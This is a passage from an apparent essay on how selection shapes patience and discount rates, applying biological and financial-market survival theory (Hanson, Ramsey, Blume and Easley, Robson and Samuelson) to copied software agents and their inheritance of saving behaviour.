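The 2012 model weakens part of this argument, because it implies that removing sex would not make an agent more patient when choosing between helping its present offspring and its later ones. Hanson's argument is stronger for wealth that an agent could use up or leave to its successors, since exact copying removes the halving in that case.

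Peter McCluskey questioned whether asexual reproduction would prevail. He wrote that DNA has always been able to reproduce without sex, but it evolved sexual reproduction, which takes more resources, because it allows better adaptation. He saw no sign that this was about to change permanently. He also doubted that a parent with 1,000 exact copies and one unique child would value another copy more than a second unique child. Biological selection would favor the copy, leaving aside the benefits of adaptation, but he suspected that this depends on all organisms having roughly equal influence. For example, a trillion copies isolated in experiments could dominate any average and have no effect on society.

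Hanson answered that two things had changed. First, until recently, organisms had few long-term investments to make other than children, so asexual lines could gain little from caring more about the distant future. Humans now also choose between having more children and investing so that their children can have more. Second, sex had been the only effective way to share information about how to build better organisms. Uploads (software copies of human minds) and AIs might instead trade component designs and knowledge on a vast scale.

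This reply answers McCluskey's point only if programs can trade improvements without mixing the traits that determine how they save. Steve Witham, another participant, argued that any offspring whose information comes from more than one source is a product of sex, whatever the mechanism. Hanson responded that an agent could inherit its values from one parent and collect its beliefs from many sources. He thought values could reach an evolutionary equilibrium while agents were still discovering new facts, because there are far fewer possible basic values than possible beliefs.

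If Hanson is right, relatedness here means the chance that a successor keeps the part of the program that governs saving. A program could replace nearly all of its code and still pass that part on intact. But that part may not be separate from the rest. A planning module bought from another lineage could bring its own time horizon, and the buyer's successors would then inherit their saving behavior from both lineages.

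Witham also suggested that reproduction is the only value that counts in evolution, and that everything else is a belief about how to reproduce. Hanson replied that this depends on whether "genes", broadly defined to include more than DNA, can directly encode the goal of dominating the population in the long run. So far that goal has been too abstract to encode, so life has had to rely on more direct values that serve it. This makes perfect inheritance less attractive, because a lineage may need to revise those values when its environment changes. A lineage that aimed at long-run growth itself could change its methods and keep its goal.

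### Memes and digital successors

Relatedness can be far lower than one half. Hanson considered memes, which are ideas or habits that spread from one mind to another. He imagined a meme that could reduce its present host's consumption to benefit a future host who had a 10% chance of carrying the same meme. For the meme to break even, the benefit must be ten times the lost consumption, compared with twice for a gene. The discount per step is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, against 0.69 for a gene. If both steps took equally long, the meme's discount rate would be 3.3 times the gene's. The discount would be similarly steep for a program's habit of saving if that habit were in a component that successors usually replace.

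The same arithmetic applies to digital successors. Let the fidelity f be the chance that a successor keeps its predecessor's disposition to save. If a new successor takes over the property every T years, imperfect inheritance adds −ln(f)/T to the yearly discount rate. With 99% fidelity and weekly succession, it adds a continuously compounded rate of about 52% a year, so a benefit one year away keeps 59% of its weight.

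The table gives the added yearly rate for other combinations. The fidelities are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Fidelity per succession | Weekly succession | Monthly succession | Yearly succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 548% | 126% | 10.5% |
| 99% | 52% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0.10% |
| 99.99% | 0.52% | 0.12% | 0.01% |

With 99% fidelity and weekly succession, the discount rate is more than 20 times Rogers's rate for people, even though a human child is far less like its parent. This is because small errors accumulate over the roughly 1,500 weekly successions that fit into one human generation. A line with weekly succession could lose the trait in only about one succession in 2,200 if its discount rate were to be as low as 2.4% a year.

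A perfect copy of a program's files does not guarantee high fidelity in this sense, because the successor may receive different instructions or further training, and either could change how it saves. Value drift, a change in what an agent or its successors want over time or over repeated copying, has the same effect as a copying error if it removes the disposition to save. The table also assumes that errors are independent and that a line never regains a lost trait. If lost traits often return, distant benefits keep more of their weight.

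Successions may also happen at random, for instance when an operator deletes a program and its heir takes over the servers. The risk of deletion adds nothing to the discount rate if the heir is an exact copy, but with an imperfect heir, a deletion rate of d adds d(1 − f), where f is the heir's fidelity. At a deletion rate of 5% a month, a program whose heir has 90% fidelity adds 0.5% a month to its discount rate, compared with 5% if it had no heir.

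### When an agent avoids the penalty

An agent that collects its own returns avoids the penalty, because its relatedness to itself is one. Suppose a program buys a server, runs for five years with its disposition to save unchanged, and then leaves the server to a successor with 50% fidelity. Imperfect inheritance does not affect the value of the first five years of income, but it halves the value of income after that. Spread over the five years, this is equivalent to a discount rate of about 14% a year. The rate for weekly succession with 99% fidelity is 52%, so infrequent succession can make up for poor copying.

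An agent that stays in operation can still lose its patience if it changes. Hanson expected future asexual agents to change themselves during their lives, so that their grandchildren could be very different from them. An agent that rewrites itself every week, with a 1% chance each time of losing its disposition to save, faces the same 52% annual rate as a line of weekly successors. It still owns its savings, but it may no longer reinvest them.

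The penalty also cancels when an agent chooses only between making copies now and making them later, since every copy has the same chance of keeping the trait. In the earlier example, a program makes one copy at the age of one month and two at two months, so its line doubles every month if copying is exact. If one copy in ten loses the trait, the number of programs with the trait grows by a factor of only 1.87 a month. A copy made next month then counts for 0.54 of one made now, instead of 0.5. Imperfect copying slightly lowers the favoured discount rate in this case because it slows the line's growth.

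For inherited property, however, differences in fidelity can decide which investments are worth making. In a population of constant size with weekly succession, an investment that returns 20% a year benefits a line with 99.9% fidelity but harms one with 99% fidelity. Selection should therefore favour lines that preserve their disposition to save across successions, unless this also prevents them from adapting. McCluskey saw the ability to adapt as the advantage of sex.

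## Working out who ends up with the wealth in a market

When selection depends on wealth, traders compete on both how accurately they forecast and how much they save, so working out who wins a market means weighing patience against accuracy.

### Ramsey's two classes

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, considered a country of families that live for ever and discount future utility at different rates. A family that can borrow and lend at an interest rate r values £1 now and £(1 + r) next year equally, because it can exchange one for the other. Patient and impatient families therefore value future money alike, but their spending changes differently over time. A family whose discount rate is below r saves, and its spending rises, while a family whose discount rate is above r runs down its capital and borrows what it can, and its spending falls.

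Ramsey assumed that some finite income buys the greatest possible utility, which he called bliss, and that nobody can live on less than a certain minimum. Once spending has stopped changing, families with a discount rate below the interest rate r must have reached bliss, and those with a rate above r must be down to the minimum. He concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

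The conjecture depends on families caring about their heirs. Ramsey also considered people who ignore their heirs, start work with no capital and spend all their savings before they die. The patient still save when young and the impatient still borrow, but nobody leaves wealth to heirs, so the patient never come to own the country's capital.

Ramsey's argument describes a society that has already reached a steady state. Becker (1980) confirmed the conjecture for that case in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, after adding a rule that no household's capital can fall below zero. Mitra and Sorger (2013) explain in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that Becker's model has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household consumes its wage. The interest rate equals the most patient household's discount rate,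 because at any higher rate that household would keep saving and push the return down. The other households would like to borrow at that rate, but the rule prevents it.

A household can own all the capital and still consume little more than the others. Suppose that two households use the technology from the golden-rule example, supply equal labour, and discount at 1% and 3%. Capital accumulates until one more unit yields 6%, of which 5% covers wear. Each household then earns a wage of about 1.40 units per period, and the patient household gets another 0.20 from its capital, so it consumes about 14% more than the impatient one. If there were 99 impatient households instead of one, the patient household would consume about eight times as much as each of them.

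The borrowing limit protects impatient households. Mitra and Sorger report that in 1982 Truman Bewley studied a similar economy without the limit and found that the consumption of all but the most patient households falls to zero within a finite time. Without the limit, impatient households can borrow against their future wages to consume more today, until they owe everything they earn.

Mitra and Sorger prove that if time is continuous, the most patient household owns all the capital from some date on. This can fail if households make decisions only at separate dates. In one known example, an impatient household keeps regaining capital, and in another, the most patient household's capital repeatedly drops to zero.

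The proof assumes that households foresee all future wages and interest rates. *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models with Heterogeneous Agents* (Beaumont, Culham and Kercheval, 2013) assumes much less foresight, in a market where everyone has logarithmic utility. Agents know the odds of each dividend but nothing about one another's wealth or patience, and they may predict prices badly. The less patient agents' holdings still shrink towards zero exponentially fast. If several agents tie for most patient, they divide the asset in proportion to their initial holdings.

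### Why forecasts matter

Unlike the households in Ramsey's and Becker's models, traders in most markets disagree about what will happen, and a patient trader can lose its savings on bad bets.

In Blume and Easley's first model of this, from 1992, each trader follows a fixed rule for how much to save and how to divide its savings among bets on tomorrow's outcome. They explain in their later survey that the winner is the trader whose share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate. A trader with the highest saving rate achieves this if it divides its savings among the outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. A trader with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility would choose to do so, but one with correct beliefs and a different attitude to risk may not, and can lose to a trader whose beliefs are wrong.

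Suppose a risky asset returns an average of four percentage points a year more than a safe one, with a standard deviation of 20%. The textbook rule is to put a fraction of wealth in the risky asset equal to its expected extra return divided by the product of its variance and the curvature of utility (how fast extra consumption loses its value, with 1 for logarithmic utility). An accurate trader with a curvature of 2 puts half its wealth in the risky asset, and its investments grow 1.5 points a year faster than the safe asset. An optimist with the same curvature who expects an extra return of eight points puts all its wealth in the risky asset, and its investments grow 2 points a year faster than the safe asset. If both save the same fraction of their wealth, the optimist's wealth grows half a point a year faster than the accurate trader's.

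Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. He found that, among traders with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous. In the example, the result changes because the optimist expects to be rich and so, under standard preferences, consumes an extra 1.5% of its wealth each year. Its investments put it ahead by only half a point, so the accurate trader gains on it by a full point a year.

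Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. They found that discount factors and beliefs, not attitudes to risk, determine which consumers survive. The theorem requires total consumption to stay within fixed bounds. It applies to competitive markets that are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible outcome at every date.

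### The survival index

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) derives the result for the simplest case, in which one of a fixed set of outcomes occurs each period, independently of the past. Outcome k has true probability pₖ, and trader i believes its probability is qᵢₖ.

For every possible history up to a date t, the market sells a claim that pays one unit of consumption if that history occurs. A trader buys each claim until the expected value of one more unit is proportional to its price. For trader i, that value is

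δᵢᵗ × Qᵢ × uᵢ′(cᵢ),

where δᵢ is its discount factor, Qᵢ is the probability that it gives to the history, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is its marginal utility, the utility of an extra unit when it already consumes cᵢ. Another trader, j, faces the same price. Dividing one trader's condition by the other's removes the price and leaves

uᵢ′(cᵢ)/uⱼ′(cⱼ) = K × (δⱼ/δᵢ)ᵗ × Qⱼ/Qᵢ,

where K is a constant that depends on the traders' initial wealth.

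The next step is to take logarithms and divide by t. Over a long history, each outcome occurs about as often as its true probability implies, so the average of log Qᵢ per period approaches Σ pₖ log qᵢₖ. The constant K no longer matters, and

(1/t) log[uᵢ′(cᵢ)/uⱼ′(cⱼ)] → sⱼ − sᵢ,

where

sᵢ = log δᵢ − Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qᵢₖ).

This is the survival index. The sum is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs, which measures how far they are from the truth. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise.

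If trader j has a higher index than trader i, the ratio of trader i's marginal utility to trader j's grows without limit. Trader j's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because total consumption is limited. Trader i's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if its consumption falls towards zero. So consumption falls towards zero for every trader whose index is below the highest. The curvature of utility affects how quickly this happens, but not which traders it happens to.

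A trader with the highest index may not survive if others tie with it. For example, an accurate trader might tie with some more patient but mistaken rivals whose beliefs lie on either side of its own. Whatever outcomes chance produces, they favour one of the rivals. Blume and Easley show that the accurate trader then vanishes if there are four or more possible outcomes. But such exact ties should be rare.

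### Patience against accuracy

Suppose that traders bet on one toss of a fair coin each period. A trader that believes heads has a 60% chance pays a cost, in relative entropy, of

½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4) = 0.02041

per period. The difference between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.97 is worth log 0.99 − log 0.97, which is also 0.02041 to five decimal places. A patient trader with this mistaken belief is therefore almost exactly level with an accurate trader whose factor is 0.97. (The accurate trader is ahead in the sixth decimal place. With logarithmic utility, it would need over 300,000 periods to double its relative wealth on average.)

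If the patient trader's belief is 58%, the penalty for its error is only 0.0130 and it wins. The table shows the penalty for other beliefs when a trader has a discount factor of 0.99, and how patient an accurate rival must be to match that trader.

| Believed chance of heads | Cost per toss | Discount factor of an accurate rival that ties |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.990 |
| 52% | 0.0008 | 0.989 |
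| 55% | 0.0050 | 0.985 |
| 58% | 0.0130 | 0.977 |
| 60% | 0.0204 | 0.970 |
| 70% | 0.0872 | 0.907 |

The cost of a small error is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so doubling the error from five to ten points quadruples the cost. Patience can make up for moderate mistakes but not for large ones. For example, a trader that considers an outcome impossible invests nothing in it and loses everything if it occurs.

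The number of bets matters too. If the discount factors apply to a month but the coin is flipped every day, a mistaken trader makes 30 bad bets a month. The accurate trader with a monthly factor of 0.97 then overtakes the trader with 0.99 if the latter believes the chance of heads is more than 51.8%. We should therefore expect accuracy to matter more, relative to patience, in markets where agents bet often.

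These results describe the very long run, and luck can hide them for some time. If the trader with the 58% belief and its accurate rival start with equal wealth and logarithmic utility, the patient trader has only about a 69% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses.

The index treats beliefs as fixed, but traders can learn. A trader that sees hundreds of tosses should notice that heads comes up about half the time. In Blume and Easley's analysis, markets favour traders that update by the rules of probability and start with the truth among the hypotheses they consider. Among these traders, those that consider a smaller range of hypotheses learn faster. But an error stops reducing a trader's share of the wealth as the trader corrects it, whereas being less patient than others keeps reducing that share at the same rate every period. If every trader eventually learns the truth, the most patient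 should therefore end up with the wealth.

The index also assumes that the true probabilities don't depend on who is rich. Norman gives an example in which they do. One trader always gives outcome 0 a 60% probability, and an equally patient trader always gives outcome 1 a 60% probability. The true probability is 60% for whichever outcome the market as a whole considers more likely, so the trader who gains an early lead tends to become right and stay ahead. In a market like this, a more patient trader could make its own forecast accurate by becoming rich enough to dominate the average opinion.

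### Why growth changes the result

The proof that the less fit trader vanishes assumes that total consumption is bounded. If the economy keeps growing, every trader's marginal utility can keep falling forever, and the curvature of their utility functions then affects who ends up with the wealth.

Consider an economy that grows at a steady rate g, with no uncertainty. An agent has a rate of pure time preference θ and a curvature of γ, so a 1% rise in its consumption makes an extra unit worth about γ% less to it. At an interest rate r, its consumption grows at the rate (r − θ)/γ. If it owns almost everything, its consumption must grow as fast as the economy, which requires

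r = θ + γg.

At that interest rate, the consumption of any agent with a lower value of θ + γg grows faster than the economy, so that agent's share rises. Only the agent with the lowest value can keep its position.

Suppose agent A has a pure time preference of 3% and a curvature of 1, while agent B has a pure time preference of 1% and a curvature of 3.

| Growth rate | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
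|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 1% | B |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% | B |
| 1% | 4% | 4% | tie |
| 2% | 5% | 7% | A |
| 4% | 7% | 13% | A |

At 2% growth, the more impatient agent ends up with the wealth, because B, the more patient one, expects to be richer later and so saves less now. In an economy that doesn't grow, B doesn't have this reason to save less, and who ends up with the wealth depends only on the agents' rates of pure time preference.

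Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, derives an index of this kind from an investor's patience, relative risk aversion (curvature) and accuracy of belief. The investor with the lowest index survives. Mistaken beliefs raise the index, so a moderate error could erase A's lead at 2% growth. If A also had to bet on one fair coin toss a year and believed the chance of heads was 60%, its index would rise from 5% to just over 7%, and B would narrowly win.

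B loses its share slowly and can regain it. Once A owns nearly everything, the interest rate is 5% and B's consumption grows by about 1.3% a year. B gets richer, but its share halves in about a century. If growth then stopped, the interest rate would fall to 3%, A's consumption would stay constant, and B's would grow by about 0.7% a year. B would regain its share about as quickly as it had lost it. Since growth can't continue for ever, B, the patient agent, has the advantage in the end, though a long boom could reduce it to a tiny share first.

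Relative risk aversion, which measures the curvature of utility, need not be constant. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) study traders who differ only in their beliefs, and show that accurate forecasters win if either total consumption or relative risk aversion has an upper limit. If both can increase indefinitely, mistaken traders may keep a substantial share. This is because selection widens the gap between traders' marginal utilities, but when relative risk aversion is very high, a huge gap in marginal utility may correspond to a small gap in consumption.

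The same reasoning applies to patience. Suppose that the value of an extra unit of consumption halves with every ten more units an agent consumes, and that two agents' discount rates differ by two percentage points. The ratio of their marginal utilities doubles every 35 years, so the gap in their consumption widens by ten units each time. If they start with 100 units each and the economy also doubles every 35 years, the patient agent has only 50.02% of total consumption after 350 years. These preferences are extreme, though, because an extra unit would by then be worth practically nothing to either agent.

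### When traders cannot make every bet

Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, note that markets can also fail to select accurate traders if discount factors are correlated with beliefs, or if markets are incomplete. With such a correlation, the most patient traders may also be the most mistaken, and in incomplete markets a mistake can become an advantage.

In a complete market, an accurate trader can profit from an optimist by selling it claims on the good outcomes it overrates. If only one asset is traded, the accurate trader can't make that bet. Blume and Easley describe how optimists may then push the asset's price so high that accurate traders prefer to consume more now and save less. Saving less is a sensible response to the price, but it eventually eliminates the accurate traders.

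Whether this happens depends on curvature. Suppose two traders have a discount factor of 0.97 and a curvature of 0.5, and the only asset they can hold returns 2% per period on average, with small fluctuations. The trader who correctly expects 2% saves 96.0% of its wealth each period. An optimist who expects 4% saves 97.9%, because the investment looks more rewarding. Both earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth grows 2% per period faster. This advantage is almost as large as the gap between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.97.

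With a curvature of 2, the optimist would save less than the accurate trader because it would expect to be rich enough already, and a pessimist would save the most. With logarithmic utility, all three would save 97%. This fits with Sandroni's point, reported by Blume and Easley, that traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs have an advantage even in incomplete markets.

Borrowing limits can also keep less fit traders in the market. A trader that can't borrow against its future wages can't lose them through impatience or bad bets, so it always has some income to start again with. Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, lists several studies of incomplete markets in which traders with different beliefs survive together indefinitely, including one where they do so because loans must be backed by collateral. Impatient programs that can sign away their future earnings may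 end up with nothing, as in Bewley's model, while those that can't may own no servers but still keep what they earn from work.

### When saving and risk-taking come apart

In complete markets with standard preferences, accurate traders end up with the wealth because any investment advantage a mistaken trader has comes with lower saving. Investment and saving are linked because a single number, the curvature, describes both how much an agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. Epstein-Zin preferences use a separate number for each.

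Suppose the accurate trader and the optimist in the earlier example keep their aversion to risk but respond to expected wealth as logarithmic savers do. Both then consume the same fraction of their wealth, whatever return they expect. The optimist no longer loses 1.5% of its wealth each year through extra consumption, so it keeps its half-point lead from investing.

That calculation holds prices fixed, but Dindo finds the same failure when prices adjust. In his model, a trader with correct beliefs can vanish even if everyone has the same discount factor and attitude to risk. If all traders are more averse to risk than a logarithmic trader, a moderate optimist can win because its optimism offsets its excessive caution. If the optimism is too strong, both traders may survive, since each does better at the prices the other would set. If the traders are less averse to risk than a logarithmic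 trader and the mistaken one is a pessimist, each can do worse at the other's prices, and early luck may then decide which of them takes everything.

Dindo generalises the survival index by using the discount factor and beliefs that would lead a logarithmic trader to make the same choices as the actual trader. These "effective" values depend on market prices as well as the trader's own preferences, so patience and accuracy alone no longer determine whether a trader survives. Saving still matters a great deal. In a related model by David Easley and Liyan Yang, which Dindo cites, an investor with a special aversion to losses invests badly and normally vanishes, but can dominate if it saves more than its rival.

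### Surviving and affecting prices

When one trader has the highest survival index, market prices come to reflect its beliefs. Suppose a trader who believes a fair coin has a 58% chance of landing heads ends up with almost all the wealth because it is more patient. The price of a claim on heads then approaches 58% of the price of a guaranteed payment. This error is permanent because the accurate trader has almost no wealth left to correct it.

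A trader may also continue to affect prices after it has become negligible. Kogan and colleagues count a trader as extinct if its share of total consumption falls to zero, and as affecting prices if the values of claims on future consumption remain different from what they would be if everyone shared its rival's beliefs. Prices depend on changes in the share as well as its size, so a share that shrinks towards zero but fluctuates fast enough can still affect them. They show that, for traders who differ only in their beliefs, this requires unbounded relative risk aversion, so it shouldn't happen with logarithmic utility.

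In Becker's model, impatient households survive on their wages and may do nearly all the consuming, but their impatience doesn't affect the long-run interest rate. A single household with a discount rate of 1% is enough to bring that interest rate down to 1%, even if 99 others have discount rates of 3%.

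## Adjusting for risk and uncertain forecasts

A reward may disappear, or turn out to be worth much less than expected, while a patient program waits for it. A program that allows for this risk will often take a smaller reward now, and an observer could easily mistake its caution for impatience. How much it should allow for the risk depends on the information it has and on whether the risk affects its copies separately or all together.

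### Known and unknown risks

Suppose a customer owes a program R credits, due in t months, and has a constant chance λ per month of going out of business. The payment arrives with probability e^(−λt), so the program should accept any immediate offer above Re^(−λt). If λ is 2%, then 110 credits due in three months are worth 103.6 now, and the program should turn down an offer of 100. If the wait is six months, the 110 credits are worth only 97.6, and it should take the 100. Delaying both the offer and the payment by a year wouldn't change either decision, because the extra year of risk reduces both values in the same proportion.

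But the program may not know λ. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied a risk that is constant but of unknown size. Suppose half of all customers are reliable, with a 1% chance of failing each month, while the other half have a 20% chance, and the program can't tell them apart. It should discount the next month at 10.5%, the average of the two. But nearly all customers still in business after two years are reliable, so it should discount the following month at only 1.1%.

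With many possible risks, the program should average e^(−λt) over all of them, weighting each by its probability. If small risks are more likely than large ones, according to an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

This is hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows. At a delay of t, the rate is k/(1 + kt). The table compares the program's weight on a later payment when the risk is known to be 10% a month with its weight when the risk is uncertain but known to average 10%.

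| Delay | Known risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 91% |
| 6 months | 55% | 63% |
| 12 months | 30% | 45% |
| 24 months | 9% | 29% |
| 60 months | 0.2% | 14% |

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a choice when both payments are delayed equally. Offered 100 credits now or 150 in six months, the program with the unknown risk takes the 100, because it values the later payment at 150/1.6, or 93.8. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth 45.5 and 53.6, and it chooses the 150. People often reverse their choices in the same way, and economists have usually taken this as a sign of poor self-control. Sozou's program does it without lacking self-control, since it maximises its expected payment.

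### Changing one's mind

Suppose the program chooses the 150 credits a year in advance and can reconsider when the 100 are due. It should still choose the 150. The customer has survived for a year, which is evidence that it is reliable, so the program's estimate of the average risk has dropped from 10% to 4.5% a month. The 150 credits are now worth 118, and waiting looks even better than at the start, when the program had no evidence about the customer.

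Dasgupta and Maskin object in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's account explains why a newcomer might take the 100 credits while someone planning a year ahead prefers the 150, but not why the same person would plan to wait and then give in. Collins makes the same point in *Evolution and irrationality*, using an example about bottles of wine. A program would give in if it kept no record of how long the customer had survived, because it would start again from an estimate of 10%.

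Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, based on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Their example is a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are more nourishing but likely to ripen later, though either fruit might ripen early. As the days pass and neither ripens, the chance of an early meal shrinks. This reduces the expected value of waiting for the blackberries more, because the bird had more to gain from getting them early.

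The same thing could happen to a program choosing between two jobs. One pays 100 credits and is due to finish in 10 days, with a 30% chance of finishing sooner. The other pays 120 and is due in 20 days, with a 60% chance of finishing sooner. All early finishing dates are equally likely, and each payment has a 3% risk per day of falling through. At the start, the larger job is worth 80.5 credits and the smaller one 77.8. If neither has finished after about five days, the smaller job becomes the better choice, so a program that can still switch gains by doing so. Switching becomes a mistake only if the program applies the same habit to jobs with fixed dates.

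Robson and Samuelson object that both models assume evolution maximises total undiscounted consumption. If evolution maximises population growth instead, creatures discount the future even when there is no uncertainty. Robson and Samuelson also prefer to keep an agent's preferences separate from the risks around it, unless the evidence requires assuming that evolution built those risks into the preferences. This separation is natural for a program that estimates each risk as it arises.

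### Risks that strike every copy at once

So far we have considered the risk to a single reward. A lineage with thousands of copies faces many risks, and their effect on the lineage depends greatly on whether the copies share them.

A copy might take a gamble that gives it an even chance of becoming three copies and, if it fails, only a one-in-five chance of surviving. If thousands of copies take the gamble independently, about half succeed, and the lineage grows by a factor of (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6 each round.

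Now suppose that all the copies succeed or fail together. The lineage then multiplies by 3 in good rounds and by 0.2 in bad ones. Over a long run, good and bad rounds are about equally common, and one of each multiplies the lineage by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is a factor of about 0.77 per round (the square root of 0.6). After 20 rounds, a lineage that starts with 1,000 copies typically has about six left, compared with about 12 million if the copies gamble independently.

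The average outcome is the same in both cases, 12 million copies after 20 rounds, but for the shared gamble it depends on a few extremely lucky runs. A lineage facing the shared gamble has a 25% chance of being larger than it started after 20 rounds, and a 3% chance after 100. Robson and Samuelson give the general rule that a population grows at the arithmetic mean of the possible growth factors when risks are independent and at the geometric mean when they are shared. The geometric mean is always lower if the factors differ.

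Hanson therefore expected selection in a large population to produce agents that are almost indifferent to independent risks but strongly averse to shared ones, which they would judge by the logarithm of the outcome. He thought this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse.

A lineage can also commit only some of its copies to a shared gamble. Suppose it commits a fraction f and the number of other copies stays constant. Its growth factor per round is then the square root of (1 + 2f)(1 − 0.8f). The lineage grows fastest, by 10.7% a round, when f is 37.5%, and it shrinks when f is above 75%. The fastest-growing lineage therefore passes up most of a gamble with an average return of 60%, which could look like a lack of interest in growth.

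Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, find conditions under which shared risk to fertility raises a population's growth rate if it affects the young but lowers it if it affects the old. The gamble above has no age structure, so this result doesn't apply to it.

### A common fault in identical software

Exact copies of a program are especially exposed to shared risk because they run the same code. An expired certificate or a faulty update could stop all of them on the same day. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of a fatal fault each month. If the faults are independent, a lineage of 1,000 copies loses about ten a month and can easily replace them. If each fault hits every copy at once, the lineage has a 1% chance each month of losing everything, and only a 55% chance of lasting five years, however many copies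 it has.

Running two versions whose faults are independent would help. The chance of losing both in the same month is one in 10,000, and if only one fails, the other can refill the empty servers. This partly conflicts with the case for exact copying, because a lineage that varies its code to avoid shared faults may also vary its tendency to save. The conflict disappears if the lineage can vary everything except the part that governs saving, which is the separation Hanson hoped for between inherited values and shared knowledge.

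*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes shared risks that change birth and death rates, such as a run of bad weather, from disasters that reduce the population instantly. For a program, a rise in server prices would be the first kind of risk and a fatal update would be a disaster. In the paper's model, the best behaviour maximises a sum with a separate term for each kind of risk.

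### Why shared risk raises the selected discount rate

With independent risks, the selected discount rate is the growth rate plus the death rate. Robson and Samuelson find that it is higher than this sum when risks are shared. This is because shared risk lowers the population's long-run growth rate, and therefore the sum, without changing the trade-off between early and late copies. For example, a fault that deletes 95% of a lineage, whatever the age of the copies, reduces the contributions of early and late copies in the same proportion.

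Suppose a fault strikes in one month out of ten, on average, and deletes 95% of all copies, while only 5% disappear in an ordinary month. Suppose also that the lineage grows by 34% in each ordinary month, which just offsets the crashes and leaves long-run growth at zero. The selected discount rate is then about 35% a month, compounded continuously. It is the sum of the lineage's growth rate (29%) and the deletion rate (5%) in an ordinary month, both compounded continuously, because a program that delays making a copy in such a month falls behind a lineage growing at that rate. Using long-run averages would suggest a discount rate of only 15%, since growth is zero and the average deletion rate is 14% a month, or 15% when compounded continuously.

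In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins explains the result with the extreme case of a population that either doubles every year or is wiped out. If the population is wiped out, its members' patience makes no difference, so selection can only reward the discount rate that suits a population that doubles every year.

This qualifies the earlier conclusion that the growth term disappears in the long run because no population can grow forever. The term does disappear if crowding keeps the population steady, but if rapid growth alternates with crashes, the selected rate still reflects the rapid growth, even though the population is no larger after a thousand years. Robson and Samuelson suggest this may have happened to people. Contemporary hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2% a year, while average growth over most of human history was close to zero, and occasional collapses could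 explain the difference.

The result assumes that a shared shock affects all ages equally. If its effects differ somewhat but symmetrically between ages, Robson and Samuelson find that the discount rate falls with age. The young then seem biased towards the present, but they don't reverse their choices, because the rate depends on their age when the benefit arrives, not on how soon it arrives. A trade between the ages of nine and ten that is worth making at age one is still worth making at age five. Robson and Samuelson also construct a case in which the rate rises with age, where the shocks affect newborns differently depending on their parents' age.

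### The risk of extinction

The most extreme shared risk is extinction. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner compare a constant risk of individual death, m, with a constant risk of human extinction, M. They assume there is no other reason to discount the future and work out how much weight different decision-makers should give the next period.

A selfish individual uses a discount factor of (1 − M)(1 − m), where M is the risk of extinction and m is the individual's own risk of death, since either event would end its consumption. The head of a dynasty who values every member's consumption equally uses (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, this reduces to 1 − M, leaving only the risk of extinction.

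For a genetic lineage, Growiec and Prettner replace 1 + b with (1 + b)^α, where α is less than one because a child inherits only part of its parent's genes. In a population of constant size, the discount factor is then (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1 − α). With exact copying, α is one and the result is the same as for the dynasty. The table shows the discount rates per period when m is 2%.

| Decision-maker | Extinction risk of 0.5% | Extinction risk of 1.5% |
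|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Genetic lineage with α = 0.5 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Dynasty, or line of exact copies | 0.5% | 1.5% |

An additional percentage point of extinction risk adds about one point to every discount rate, but it triples the rate for exact copies, which discount only because of extinction risk. This result depends on the extinction date being uncertain. If everyone knows when extinction will come, the discount rate before that date reflects only individual deaths. A line of exact copies with a scheduled shutdown therefore wouldn't discount anything before the shutdown and would give no weight to anything after it.

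The paradox is that a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for people who believe a particular measure will reduce the risk. The exception matters a great deal, because people normally propose such a measure to reduce the risk. If each period of existence is worth one unit, a future with an extinction risk of M per period is worth 1/M. With an unavoidable risk of 1% and an avoidable risk of another 1%, removing the avoidable part raises the value from 50 to 100. If the avoidable risk is instead 9%, removing it raises the value from 10 to 100, so the larger danger provides a stronger reason to act. The paradox holds if the unavoidable part is large. With an unavoidable risk of 10%, removing an avoidable 1% adds less than one unit, because something else will probably end the lineage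 soon anyway.

These discount rates apply to agents that value consumption at each date. A program that cares only about how many descendants it has in the distant future has no reason to hurry, since extinction destroys early and late copies alike. Extinction risk can make it reasonable for an agent that values consumption to consume more now, but selection doesn't favour lineages that do so. They leave fewer descendants if extinction doesn't happen and none if it does.

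### Noisy forecasts

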